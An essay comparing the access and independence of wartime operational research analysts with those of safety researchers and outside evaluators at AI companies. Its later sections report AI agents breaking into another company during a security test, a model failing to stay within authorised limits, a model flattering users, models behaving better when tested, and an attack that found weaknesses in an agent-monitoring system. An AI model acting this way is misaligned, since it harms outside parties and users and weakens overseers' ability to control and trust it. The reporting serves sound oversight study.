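The Eighth Air Force analysts also had a different problem with data. When they arrived, nobody was collecting the information needed to measure how accurately crews bombed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force*, a review of Charles McArthur's 1990 history of the section. So access to every file at headquarters would not have helped. The analysts had to devise procedures for collecting data and a method of calculating accuracy before they could compare one bomber group with another.

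They also hired a newspaperman, Porter Henry, to explain their findings. His monthly magazine, *Short Bursts*, used comics and jokes to teach gunners about aiming and German fighter tactics. Henry seems to have worked harder than most to make aircrews want to read the analysts' findings.

### Broad knowledge and little power

Morse and Kimball wrote the fullest American account of where a group should sit in an organisation. One of their examples is deliberately trivial. An analyst newly arrived at a field command saw soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits at four tubs, two for washing and two for rinsing. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so one rinsing tub could serve three washing tubs. The analyst suggested using the second rinsing tub for washing, which let three soldiers through in the time two had taken, and on most days the queue disappeared.

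Any soldier in the queue could have noticed this, and some probably did, but the analyst could tell someone with the power to move the tubs. Morse and Kimball made the same point about convoys. If a U-boat attack sinks three ships whatever the size of the convoy, a convoy of 30 loses 10 percent of its ships and a convoy of 60 loses 5 percent. The study that found this went to the authority that controlled convoys, and Morse and Kimball thought it would have had no effect anywhere else.

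Morse and Kimball therefore wanted a group attached high up in the headquarters of the people who ran operations, in direct personal contact with the officer who made the decisions. It should not report to a research department, and an analyst must never become a salesman for a laboratory. It also needed contacts at lower levels, because a busy officer could not be expected to come up with the right questions for it. They thought it a waste of talent to form a group before the scientists and the officers had agreed on how it would work across the normal chain of command.

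Morse and Kimball saw why officers might resist giving analysts broad knowledge but very little power. In an army or navy, knowledge, responsibility and power normally increase together, so a person who knows about the whole war also commands a large part of it. Morse and Kimball wanted to keep analysts away from decisions for a practical reason. A trained analyst who moved into an executive post might do the job very well, but he became much less useful as an analyst because having to make decisions interfered with looking at an operation impersonally. The executive also had to weigh politics, morale and tradition, which the analyst could point out but not put into numbers.

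Their rule on data was that an analyst in the field should agree with his commanding officer that, as a scientist, he would have "complete access to the data" on an assigned problem. The commanding officer had the final say over which problems the analyst studied, so he could keep records closed by not assigning the problem that required them. The National Research Council's *Operations Research* (1951) calls for "unimpeded access to information" without limiting it to assigned problems. The report is weak as independent support because Morse sat on the committee that wrote it, and it was addressed to businesses that had not yet had to grant such access.

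In practice the analysts had to argue for access. Morse and Kimball recalled that it took "a great deal of missionary work" to persuade security officers to release highly secret information to people who would only think about it. They gave no names or dates in that passage. They wrote that most of these organisational problems had been solved in one way or another by the end of the war.

### The order of July 1943

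The navy's orders provide a better-documented test, but of what the analysts could send out rather than what they could see. On 7 July 1943 a directive made the group part of the Tenth Fleet. It required all the group's work to pass through the Tenth Fleet's organisation, both for security and to prevent "wasted and conflicting efforts" caused by "wide, direct dissemination" of unchecked information. Analysts could still exchange office memoranda, but only on subjects the Tenth Fleet had already approved for investigation. Even OSRD's laboratories would receive only what the Tenth Fleet's commander authorised.

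The complaint about direct dissemination suggests that the analysts had been sending their findings to whoever could use them. Some analysts were still working at the Army Air Forces' anti-submarine headquarters in New York, which was about to lose its task to the navy. The order appears to have given the navy control over what its own analysts told another service. Some control was reasonable, because a U-boat captain who learned how American aircraft searched could change his tactics, and commands that received contradictory advice might ignore all of it.

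John Tate, the chief of Division 6, which had arranged the analysts' contract, signed the directive, and King approved it two days later. The outside employer itself thus restricted the group's freedom to circulate its work, on an occasion when it could have defended that freedom. Tate may have thought the restriction was a fair exchange for a place beside the officers who ran the whole anti-submarine war.

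King cancelled the directive in October 1944. The new terms let the central office start studies without a formal request, while the head of the Readiness Division set priorities and controlled who received reports. A section on loan to a fleet needed that fleet's permission to distribute its work, but could consult Morse on scientific questions. These terms were close to Larnder's rules at Coastal Command, but usefully added a scientific superior outside the borrowing command.

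Morse and Kimball accepted this control and added an internal review. They wanted ideas and criticism to circulate freely inside the group, but only the group's considered opinion to go to the service at large. They also wanted all reports and memoranda checked for consistency with earlier ones, conflict with current military doctrine, and undue criticism of military actions. Unlike Larnder's scientists, an American analyst might have had to convince his colleagues that his criticism was not "undue" before any officer read it.

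The demand for consistency did have a benefit, because a group whose new report contradicted an old one had to explain why it had changed its mind. Under this rule, Bomber Command's section would have had to reconcile its early advice on crew experience with Dyson's later result. But an analyst who could not convince his colleagues would have had no more chance of reaching the commander than Dyson did.

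### Who took the credit?

Neither the 1943 directive nor the 1944 terms mention credit for results. The naval group seems to have usually credited nobody in particular. Its reports represented the opinion of the whole group, and Morse and Kimball began their book by saying that it should have either no authors' names or several pages of them, then thanked their many helpers without naming any.

Credit for one of the best-known improvements in the Eighth Air Force's bombing went to an officer, Colonel Curtis LeMay. Late in 1942 he devised a tighter formation to protect his bombers from fighters. Until then, each crew had followed a leader for direction but judged for itself when to release its bombs. Crews could not do that in the new formation, so LeMay proposed that every aircraft drop its bombs when the leader did. The danger was that one mistake by the leader would make the whole formation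 miss.

The analysts had independently suspected that bombing would be more accurate if the leader controlled both direction and release. Many officers doubted this, but the analysts could now measure accuracy. They collected results from missions flown in LeMay's formation, and their evidence helped make his method standard throughout the Eighth Air Force. One popular history nevertheless credits LeMay with improving accuracy "at one stroke".

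The Strategy Bridge considers the credit to LeMay deserved but incomplete, which seems fair. McArthur, a former Eighth Air Force bombardier who became a mathematician, wrote partly to honour the analysts, but his account can be true without anyone having stolen their idea. LeMay took the risk of trying the tactic in combat, and the analysts showed that it worked. Other commanders may also have been more willing to adopt a method credited to a colonel who led bombers than one credited to a lawyer's office at headquarters.

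## What became of these terms after the war?

Many of the scientists went back to universities in 1945, and the armed services kept much smaller groups. The US Navy's had only 25 scientists. Over the next twenty years operational research became a profession and moved into industry, and in Britain the Ministry of Defence put most military operational research under central control. These changes affected what analysts could see and how easily they could disagree with the people they advised.

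### A club, a journal and a theory of queues

The Operational Research Club that British analysts founded in 1948 later became the OR Society, according to *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001). They started a journal in 1950, and the Americans formed their own society in the same decade. Philip Morse, who had led the navy's wartime group, persuaded a reluctant MIT that the subject deserved academic study and founded a research centre there in 1953. This account of Morse comes from *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs, 2017), a history published by the organisation that grew out of his group.

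The founders of the profession still wanted analysts near the top of organizations. Blackett told analysts in the journal's first issue to watch executives at work. A National Research Council committee wrote in 1951 that operations research stopped being operations research if it was "tucked away in some obscure corner of the organization chart". But each employer decided where its analysts sat, so a society or a journal could not put them in an executive's office.

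Methods were easier to publish than records, so a journal could spread them. But the navy kept even its group's book on search theory secret for more than a decade. One method that became public began with ships waiting to unload at Pusan during the Korean War. A commander with a roomful of forms on the ships' movements asked the navy's analysts for help. John Everett saw that ships waiting for a berth resembled telephone calls waiting for a line, a problem mathematicians had studied decades earlier.

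In the simplest version of this theory, ships arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week, and one berth unloads them at an average rate of up to μ a week, with unloading times that also vary at random. A ship then spends an average of 1 ÷ (μ − λ) weeks in port. If the berth can unload ten ships a week and eight arrive, the average stay is half a week. If nine arrive, it is a whole week, so one more ship a week doubles the average stay even though the berth still has spare capacity.

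After Everett's work became public in 1957, articles about traffic and supermarket checkouts filled the journals. Everett had started with a commander's problem and a pile of records, but a mathematician could now extend the theory without either. The historian David Edgerton said in an interview with *The Santiago Boys* that operational research became more mathematical after the war, and that most of the British work was narrow and technical.

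### The Coal Board's analysts

The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, had one of the largest civilian operational research groups. The group began with one post in 1948 and had more than 100 scientists thirty years later (Harris, 1978, *Corporate Planning and Operational Research*). It was first called the Field Investigation Group, which suggests that its scientists were expected to go and look at the mines.

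The Coal Board's Field Investigation Group was part of its Scientific Department, according to the title of a 1960–62 file in The National Archives, *Development of Scientific Department Field Investigation Group*. The group's head therefore probably reported to the head of that department, which would have put the group further from the chairman than Blackett's section had been from its commander-in-chief. By the 1970s the group had become the Operational Research Executive.

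Harris described the Executive as a federation of small teams, each working continuously with a matching team of managers. One team, for example, helped the Board's planners and built them corporate planning models. This arrangement gave the analysts regular contact with decision-makers, much as Blackett had wanted. It probably also gave the managers a large say in choosing the problems, since a team that worked with planners year after year would mostly study planning.

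Harris thought it equally important that the group formally reviewed its achievements every year. This made the analysts find out whether their advice had worked. But it could also have discouraged them from studying anything managers were likely to resist, because advice that nobody took would look like a failure.

One analyst, a senior member of the Executive, did take on an unwelcome subject. In an internal document written as part of their normal duties, the analyst made allegations about how the Board bought, stocked and maintained powered roof supports, the hydraulic props that hold up the roof at a coalface. The Board held an internal inquiry, and in April 1973 a member of parliament asked for a public one. The minister refused, saying that the Board's independent, government-appointed auditors had found no substance in the allegations, though they had suggested some detailed improvements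 (Hansard, 1973). The Board had also agreed to let outside experts review its purchasing.

The subject came up again in June 1974, when a select committee of MPs published its own report on the Board's purchasing of roof supports. By then the Board had accepted some of the recommendations in a separate report on its purchasing procedures and was considering others (Hansard, 1974). The analyst may still have been wrong, and the MPs may have had other reasons for taking an interest. But someone inside the Executive could see enough of the Board's purchasing to criticise it in writing, and outsiders then examined the matter. No one at Bomber Command could have expected that in wartime. It would be useful to know how the Board treated the analyst afterwards, because colleagues with similar doubts would have been watching.

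The National Archives' catalogue for *National Coal Board and British Coal Corporation* lists the group's reports from 1948 to 1999. Pidd writes that privatisation broke up the large groups in coal, steel and energy. Some of their work went to outside firms, which had to win contracts from the managers they advised.

### One establishment for three services

In July 1964 Peter Thorneycroft, the Defence Secretary, told Parliament that he would put his Chief Scientific Adviser in charge of the operational research of the navy, army and RAF. Most of the work and staff would move to the army's research establishment at West Byfleet in Surrey, which would become a central defence establishment (Hansard). The government had promised closer co-ordination in an earlier policy paper.

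The wartime dispute over the Bay of Biscay patrols had shown a good reason for this. Analysts who answered to the Chief Scientific Adviser could compare what an aircraft achieved for the navy with what it achieved for the RAF, and no admiral or air marshal could stop them reporting the result. The RAF had also suffered because nobody could combine related work in different commands.

The drawback was distance from operations, which had already harmed Fighter Command's section after its move to Garston. The army's analysts were already at West Byfleet, so they lost less by the change than those of the other two services. Thorneycroft said "most", not all, so some analysts may have stayed with the forces they studied. But the scientists who moved had to ask for records and conversations that they had once come across during the day at headquarters. They also answered to an adviser who commanded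 no operations and so had less need for quick results.

It is hard to tell whether their work got worse. A central staff would naturally take on questions about future weapons and budgets, and it would be unfair to judge its answers by the standard of Williams's advice on depth charges.

### Ackoff pronounces the subject dead

The most famous complaint about what the profession had lost came from Russell Ackoff, an American professor who had helped build it. He had influenced the first British university programme in operational research in the early 1960s. In 1978 he gave two papers at the OR Society's conference in York. In the first, *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979), he blamed academic operational research for scattering and displacing analysts within their organisations, and for destroying the mix of disciplines in their teams.

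He thought analysts had stopped taking problems as they came, and instead looked for ones that suited their favourite techniques and distorted others until they fitted. Managers then had less reason to keep them close. According to an INFORMS column (2010), he predicted that analysts would sink from senior management's inner circle to a quantitative group under one senior manager, and then to a more specialised group further down. There they would seldom hear what worried senior managers, so they would find it even harder to choose useful problems.

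In *Changing the Future of Operations Research*, also published in 1979, an American critic feared that other fields would absorb the subject if it did not change.

Ackoff's remedy was for analysts to plan with the people who would carry out the plans. They would help an organisation design the future it wanted, instead of predicting a future and preparing for it as they had before. He also attacked the profession's pursuit of objectivity. His approach might well have restored access, since people talk to someone who is helping them. It would have done less for independence, because analysts would have been judging their own plans.

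Pidd, who reviewed the attack as president of the OR Society in 2000, thought Ackoff was partly right. Ackoff was mainly criticising American universities, and most British degree courses already included practical projects in organisations. When the Society surveyed British practice in the mid-1980s, analysts reported little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques, although simpler quantitative methods were common. They also said that success depended on political skill. Members decided for themselves what counted as operational research, so varied answers were likely, but the survey does not suggest that practitioners had become absorbed in mathematics.

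Research for the Society in the 1990s found that large groups were thriving in government departments, but many groups outside government had closed, mainly because of privatisation or competitive pressure. It also found that some groups had been poor at explaining their value to managers. Mathematics does not explain these closures either. Ackoff deserves some credit for expecting large bureaucracies to disappear and take the old kind of operational research with them.

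Some analysts thought the profession could protect them. Pidd suspected that some of the Society's members wanted it to define and defend proper operational research, which would require sanctions against people who broke the rules. He called this view the "exclusive sect", though he allowed that people who understood a subject were better placed to define it than outsiders. A professional standard can help an analyst under pressure, because it lets him refuse to give a false answer without making the dispute personal.

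In the mid-1970s, a senator visiting a US aircraft carrier asked Admiral Isaac Kidd how dangerous Soviet missiles were to the ship. Kidd described an attack by 40 missiles and asked Larry Cohan, a US Navy analyst, how many would hit. Cohan said he would need time to work it out. That afternoon the furious admiral told him always to give a number, even with no analysis behind it, and Cohan refused. A few months later Kidd asked for him as his analyst at the Pentagon. This is Cohan's own account. He also had an employer outside the navy, so his professional standards were not his only protection.

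The OR Society could offer British analysts much less than a medical or legal body offers its members. It had about 3,000 members in 2000, hardly more than twenty years earlier, although demand for analysts' skills had risen. Graduates took jobs as business modellers or credit analysts and often had no connection with the Society. An employer who disliked its standards could hire someone who had never joined.

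### The group the US Navy kept

In August 1945 Admiral Ernest King and James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, agreed to continue the navy's group in peacetime. According to CNA's *History*, they valued its independent scientific view and thought a link with a university would preserve that independence. MIT received the contract, and the group became the Operations Evaluation Group.

Jacinto Steinhardt, its director for the next 16 years, taught at MIT two days a week during the academic year. He told his analysts that they were not there to make friends, and that an analyst was the one person who could tell the leadership it was wrong. He also dismissed at least 6 percent of his staff each year. This kept standards high, but some analysts must have feared him more than they feared the admirals.

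The group kept several of the wartime terms. Its analysts worked beside officers, collected their own data and gave advice. By about 1950, roughly half of them worked on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the navy, with the aim of having two at each specialist desk. They still belonged to a central group, so Blackett's rule that a section's head should answer to one commander never applied to them.

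Analysts could also be very close to a decision. On the night of President Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, the admiral aboard the carrier *Kitty Hawk* woke a 28-year-old analyst, Phil DePoy. The ship was preparing for a possible nuclear strike, and the admiral gave him 15 minutes to think of anything the officers had missed. DePoy realised that nearby Soviet submarines might recognise the signs of a launch when the ship turned into the wind and sped up. He was suggesting how to disguise these signs when the order to stand down came.

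The contract passed from MIT to the Franklin Institute in 1962, to the University of Rochester in 1967 and to the Hudson Institute in 1983. The group's managers came to see these outside employers as a source of instability, and in 1990 the organisation, by then called CNA, became independent with its own board of trustees. The navy remained its main customer.

Independence seems to have survived this. After the Gulf War of 1991, a CNA team led by Robin Holliday concluded that far fewer Tomahawk missiles had hit their targets than the United States had announced. Some officers were dismayed, but the navy's second most senior officer responded by ordering more detailed studies. This account comes from Boroughs's history, which CNA published, and such a history is more likely to include findings that the navy eventually accepted than those it never accepted.

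An outside contract did not protect the US Army's group, which belonged to Johns Hopkins University. The army cancelled the contract in 1961. A historian quoted by The Dupuy Institute blames distrust of the analysts, complaints about late and unfocused studies, and above all the director's short temper. The group's successor relied more on modelling and war games and less on data from the field.

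### What peace took away

About 40 percent of the navy's analysts worked at operating commands during most of the Second World War. By early 1950 only a few did, mostly helping to test weapons. When North Korea invaded the South, their group cancelled all leave and sent analysts to Hawaii, Japan and ships at sea. It grew by half over three years.

This is the best evidence on whether professionalisation caused the loss of contact with operations. The group had the same director and university contract before and after June 1950, and the profession around it was growing throughout, yet its field work shrank and then revived within months. Peace and then war can explain both changes, but the new journals and mathematics cannot. The effect of war and peace came partly through money, since Boroughs says that budgets were tight before the invasion.

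War also gave analysts results to count. In 1943 Coastal Command's scientists expected wider spacing between depth charges to raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 19 to 26 percent. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a command would need the results of about 280 attacks with each spacing:

n = 4 × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.26 × 0.74) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 283

A navy can collect those results only in wartime, because it makes no real attacks in peacetime. Exercises provide some evidence, but nobody is trying to kill the crews, and the side playing the enemy follows the navy's own idea of how an enemy behaves.

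The navy's analysts met this difficulty in the 1970s. Some of them concluded from Soviet naval journals that the Soviet navy mainly planned to stay close to home and protect its missile submarines, not to attack Atlantic shipping. One admiral reportedly asked what they had been smoking. The navy changed its mind only when secret intercepts confirmed the theory. The analysts had been free to report an unwelcome conclusion, but until the intercepts arrived they had no test that a sceptical officer had to accept.

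CNA posts analysts to the field in peacetime too. When it had 180 analysts, 40 of them worked at navy and Marine Corps commands (CNA). Postings now last two to three years, according to CNA's *Field Program*, whereas Morse limited wartime postings to six months. The longer stay gives analysts more time to win a commander's trust, but also to start sharing his views.

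## What can safety researchers in AI companies see, and who decides?

CNA's analysts could disagree with an admiral partly because the navy did not employ them. AI companies employ most of their safety researchers directly, and also control the records of how their models behave.

Three leading AI companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have each published a safety framework. Each framework sets rules for which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The frameworks describe the tests in some detail but give much less information about which records the testers can open.

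### Records inside the company

A transcript of what a model did during training or testing is the nearest thing to a bomber crew's sortie report. Safety researchers also want logs of how people use the model, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this can reveal intentions that don't show in the answer.

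None of the three companies seems to have published a list of what its own safety staff can access, so the next best evidence is the terms they offer outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give outside assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. So at least some OpenAI researchers can access these resources, though perhaps not every safety researcher can.

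In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This suggests that those teams can see most internal systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the company's automated checks of how staff use its models, on monitoring during training and on the review before staff start using a new model. Less is public about Google DeepMind.

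Security can limit access in AI companies, as it did when the RAF forbade photographs of its bombers' radar screens. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the model. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) set out non-binding plans for several levels of clearance, permissions that depended on an employee's role, and research tools that gave no direct access to weights. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by November 2026 the company had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar ones. These precautions are sensible, but somebody has to decide which safety researchers may work inside the clusters, and it isn't public who does.

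### Who advises on a release and who decides?

A release decision is the decision to make a model available to users, or to use it widely inside the company. At OpenAI, under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, staff write reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so some of these details may change.

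The group's role is advisory, like a wartime section's. But a researcher who finds something alarming usually has to convince the group before the finding reaches the chief executive with a recommendation. The framework gives individual researchers no equivalent of Dickins's right to see Harris.

The board's power to reverse a decision depends on how much it knows. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, suspected from early signs that the nonprofit controlling the company was not overseeing it as closely as the restructuring agreements intended. It thought the nonprofit might lack the staff and access to do so, but acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public.

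Anthropic gives one executive formal responsibility for its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version called this person the Responsible Scaling Officer and let staff report breaches to the officer anonymously. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safely below a danger threshold and settled questions about releasing it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in 2024. He understood the models, but he also had a large stake in their success.

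The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above them. The Trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. In February 2026, a new version of the policy introduced regular Risk Reports covering all the company's released models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports assess both the total risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic adds to what other companies already create. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on the marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve it. The extra check is most useful for these decisions, because a company can nearly always argue that its rivals would build the same thing anyway.

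In April Anthropic gave the Trust power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also made regular briefings for the Trust a formal requirement.

The February version also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause in that case if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A later revision stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, as any company is. A researcher who found the safeguards inadequate could previously point to a rule that required a pause, but now has to persuade the executives that a pause is worth what they would lose by it.

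Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's plan for dealing with a dangerous capability goes to internal councils for approval. The framework names three councils as examples, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but doesn't specify which of them makes the final decision.

### Did the findings change anything?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. This is the clearest recent case of staff findings stopping a release. It isn't publicly clear who made the final decision, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it.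 OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its AI agents broke into another company in July, which may have made it easier for the researchers to get the release stopped than it would have been a year earlier.

Their colleagues did less well in April 2025, when OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but formal evaluations and a trial with users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. The model turned out to flatter people and endorse almost anything they said, and the company withdrew the update within days. It later wrote that the release had been the wrong call. The testers had only an impression to set against the trial's numbers, which partly measured how much users liked the answers and so could not show that the model flattered them too much.

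In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate enough AI research to cross one of the company's thresholds. It determined that the model could not, but admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Because of its doubts, Anthropic published a report on that risk even though it didn't have to, and released the model.

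Later that year Anthropic did accept a delay. On 30 November it postponed pre-training, the first major stage of building a model, from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted this and that he wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* notes that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year before. That estimate may have influenced the decision, but Amodei's stated reasons don't establish that it did. The delay is more impressive because Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier, and new shareholders rarely welcome delays. Shortly before the sale, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*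 (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It is also unclear how far that contributed to the delay.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Safety researchers need to run experiments as well as read records, and experiments on large models take a lot of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

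Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed a pledge that summer to use at least 20 percent of the company's computing power for safety.

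Altman's version was broader than the original 2023 pledge, which concerned one research problem. The leaders of the team working on that problem could tell whether the computing power had arrived, though outsiders could not check either promise. "Safety" across a whole company could include the routine filtering and testing that any product needs, and the company decides what to count. Altman's version could still have been more generous if the company applied it strictly, because the original share was of a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power had since grown fivefold, 20 percent of the 2023 total would be only 4 percent of the new one.

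### Twelve frameworks graded

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined how much the published rules commit companies to. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For the twelve frameworks, the overall ceiling was 54 percent. For example, if one company scored 80 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0 and 60, they would average 40 and 30, but the ceiling would be 70.

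| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Risk treatment | 21 percent | 54 percent |
| Risk identification | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17 percent | 39 percent |

Governance, which covers who decides and who checks, had the largest gap. It is also the easiest part to improve, because changes such as appointing a risk officer don't require a scientific breakthrough. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and three other companies scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

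The scores measure written promises, and a company with a vague framework might still take great care in practice, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They also graded the frameworks against an ideal that SaferAI researchers had helped to write, so a company that disagreed with SaferAI about good risk management would lose marks. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for a policy that the company replaced two months later.

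The study found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. Commitments can also weaken when a company does explain the change, as happened at Anthropic. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The reason is plausible, but the people bound by the deadline also had the power to move it.

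### What outsiders saw before the autumn of 2026

AI companies have let outsiders test models for several years. OpenAI says it began doing so with the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. Answering a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with the British and American AI safety institutes and three independent groups. It had given assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the release candidates.

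Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often got limited access to models, limited information and little time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes further weaknesses in testing only the finished model. A dangerous model might do harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, which no test of the model can reveal. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face incident supports its point about harm before release.

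Access was already improving by then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. This is the best public evidence that Google has let outsiders examine unreleased systems. METR wrote that, except where noted in the report, it had left out nothing at the companies' request that mattered to its conclusions.

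METR had also begun to review Anthropic's risk reports. For a 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR saw some of that evidence through other projects, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

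### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI allowed two people from METR and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour and reasoning. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent two days on site and then returned twice, for a total of six days.

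The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's report. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 3,900 a day, or one every seven seconds for eight hours. They gave much of the analysis to their own AI agents, whose judgment they described as much worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

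The investigators therefore had the right material but not enough time to read it. By contrast, Bomber Command's section had dozens of people and several years to learn what they could and could not infer from sortie reports.

A smaller exercise that autumn gave outsiders more time. One person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to spot misbehaviour by its agents, and found several new weaknesses. They studied only one system, and an adversarial test doesn't require reading the whole record.

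### METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring in embedded outside evaluators, who are employed by an independent body but work inside an AI company with access to its models and records. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began giving independent evaluators employee-level access in October, starting with six METR employees. They have company laptops and office space, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything because some evidence about its models would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to read that evidence and publish their conclusions.

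Publication was the hardest point to settle. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted considerable control over what outsiders published because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can require METR to remove certain narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees. Under Larnder's rules, by contrast, reports by Coastal Command's analysts could not leave the command without its approval.

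Other evaluators at Anthropic get less. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of the August Risk Report, is in that tier. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator that hopes to sell more services with a company has a reason to judge it leniently, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

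### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for its programme, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own tests, starting in early December, and calls Transluce's access "not comparable" to an employee's.

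| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Most internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
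| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR is free to set its own priorities and choose which searches and experiments to try, although OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment's scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

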